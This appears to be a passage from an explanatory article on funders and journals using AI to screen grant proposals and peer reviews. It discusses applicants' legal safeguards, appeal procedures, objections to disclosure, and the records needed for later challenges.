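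Times Higher Education reported that CRANE's AI tool rejected proposals before any person had read them. If so, those rejections seem to have had no meaningful human involvement, and the main doubt would be whether losing the chance of a pilot grant is significant enough for the safeguards to apply. In a case like Marta's, the rejection clearly matters to the author, but a person briefly checked it, so a court would have to decide how much checking counts as meaningful.

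Equality law is better suited to patterns across many decisions. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty, partly because the force had not checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A British public funder that used a scoring model without such a check could face a similar challenge. But prestige is not a protected characteristic, so this duty does not require a funder to test for bias against little-known universities.

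### What funders offer in practice

In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who themselves work for the foundation or its suppliers, described the lack of any way to contest a rejection as the "major point of concern". They called for an appeal process with clear guidance for applicants.

The rules for the 2025 call, which opened a month before their paper appeared, make the AI screening part of the eligibility stage and allow no "redress or appeal procedure" there. They guarantee a report only to "eligible applicants", so a researcher whose proposal failed the screening could expect an email but not necessarily reasons.

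The 2025 rules also allowed applicants who failed the eligibility stage to apply again. A year later, "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) announced the one-year bar on leading a proposal. The foundation's page for the 2027 call mentions an email to rejected applicants, but no appeal. An appeal process now seems the most urgent of the 2024 paper's recommendations.

UKRI's *How we make decisions*, updated in July 2026, describes its funding decisions as "final". Applicants typically receive the expert reviewers' comments, and those whose applications reach a panel also get its feedback. If UKRI let a model reject applications before expert review, those applicants would receive neither, so UKRI would need to give them feedback another way. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a review commissioned by UKRI, Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025) support using AI for pre-screening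 but not for peer review or final decisions. They also recommend deciding in advance who is accountable for errors and setting clear rules on disclosing the use of AI.

Other funders mostly regulate how their reviewers use AI. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from using AI to assess a proposal's merit, even implicitly, or to summarise it instead of reading it in full. A statement by the ERC (2026) adds that they may not draft evaluations with AI or upload any part of a proposal to an outside system. The Estonian Research Council (2025) bans the use of generative AI in reviewing altogether, mainly to protect confidentiality. The Swiss National Science Foundation is more permissive. Its *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* allow reviewers to use AI as an aid if it doesn't replace their own judgement and they protect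 confidential data.

The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, similarly advise researchers not to rely substantially on these tools in peer review or proposal evaluation, and ask funders to be transparent about their own use. Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research* reports that the Commission has since revised the guidelines to strengthen transparency and accountability. They are not binding, so an applicant can cite them in a complaint but can't enforce them.

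These rules protect applicants from careless reviewers, but they don't give applicants a way to find out whether a reviewer broke them. A funder could at least ask every reviewer to declare any use of AI, then send the declaration to the applicant with the reviewer's comments.

### Journals

Journals usually allow appeals. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, expects its members to have a clear procedure for complaints and appeals. The standard for reversing a decision is often high, though. Under *Nature*'s policy, editors reverse a decision only if they are convinced it was a serious mistake. A reviewer's factual errors or bias count only if they affected the outcome.

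An author who suspects that an LLM wrote a review should concentrate on the review's factual mistakes, because proving that a machine wrote it is difficult and the journal may allow some AI help anyway. An author whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere, so a single rejection is less harmful than losing a grant. This is a good reason to expect more from funders than from journals, unless the next journal uses the same model.

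### Objections to telling applicants more

Applicants could use the information to game the model. This is a real risk if a funder publishes the model itself, but it could tell Marta what input the model used and why her proposal failed without releasing the weights. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also point out that a nonsensical proposal written to fool their screening would still fail expert review, though it would take up some reviewers' time. That safeguard is missing if a funder lets its model make the final judgement of merit, but letting a model do that is a bigger problem than gaming.

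Appeals also cost money. If every applicant the "la Caixa" Foundation screened out in 2026 had appealed and received a full review, the screening would have saved no expert reviews. If a quarter had appealed, experts would have had about 60 more reviews to do, an increase of 3%. The foundation could further reduce the number of extra reviews by asking applicants to identify a specific error.

Few of these appeals would end in a grant. At the error rate from the 2022 trial, only about one of the 78 removed proposals would have won. But a successful appeal could also spare a researcher the one-year bar and could reveal a fault that affected other proposals, such as the software regularly losing a page.

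A harder objection is that applicants usually can't appeal against human marks either. The "la Caixa" rules exclude appeals at every later stage, where experts do all the scoring. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that the screening is different because its human check is shallow and the checkers have an incentive to agree with the model. Marta's request also differs from an appeal against three expert reviews, because she is asking for a first expert assessment, which most other applicants received without having to ask, rather than a second one.

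This argument supports a rule that anyone rejected mainly because of a machine score can request one full human review by people who haven't seen the score. The funder doesn't have to reopen every academic judgement, and the rule works even if nobody can explain the model.

### Records for a later challenge

None of this works unless the funder can reconstruct what happened. Technopolis Group recommends recording the tool's purpose and version, the part of the application it analysed, the responsible reviewer, and whether that person accepted, changed or rejected the output. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues would also log every flag, including those the experts overruled. The table lists further records that Marta's case would require.

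| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The notice given to applicants | Whether they knew that a model might score their work |
| The exact text the model received | Whether a page was missing or a clue revealed the author |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether someone else can repeat the score |
| The score, the cut-off and any written review | How close the decision was and whether the reasons contain errors |
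| The checker's name, time spent and own reasons | Whether the human involvement was meaningful |
| All flags and final decisions, by group | How often people follow the model and whether some groups fare worse |
| Results of swap tests and sampled full reviews | Whether one applicant's complaint fits a wider pattern |

The checker should write down reasons before anyone complains, since reasons written afterwards may be only a defence of the decision. The funder should also save the model's original output rather than rely on rerunning the model, because a commercial provider may withdraw that version before an appeal or court case begins.
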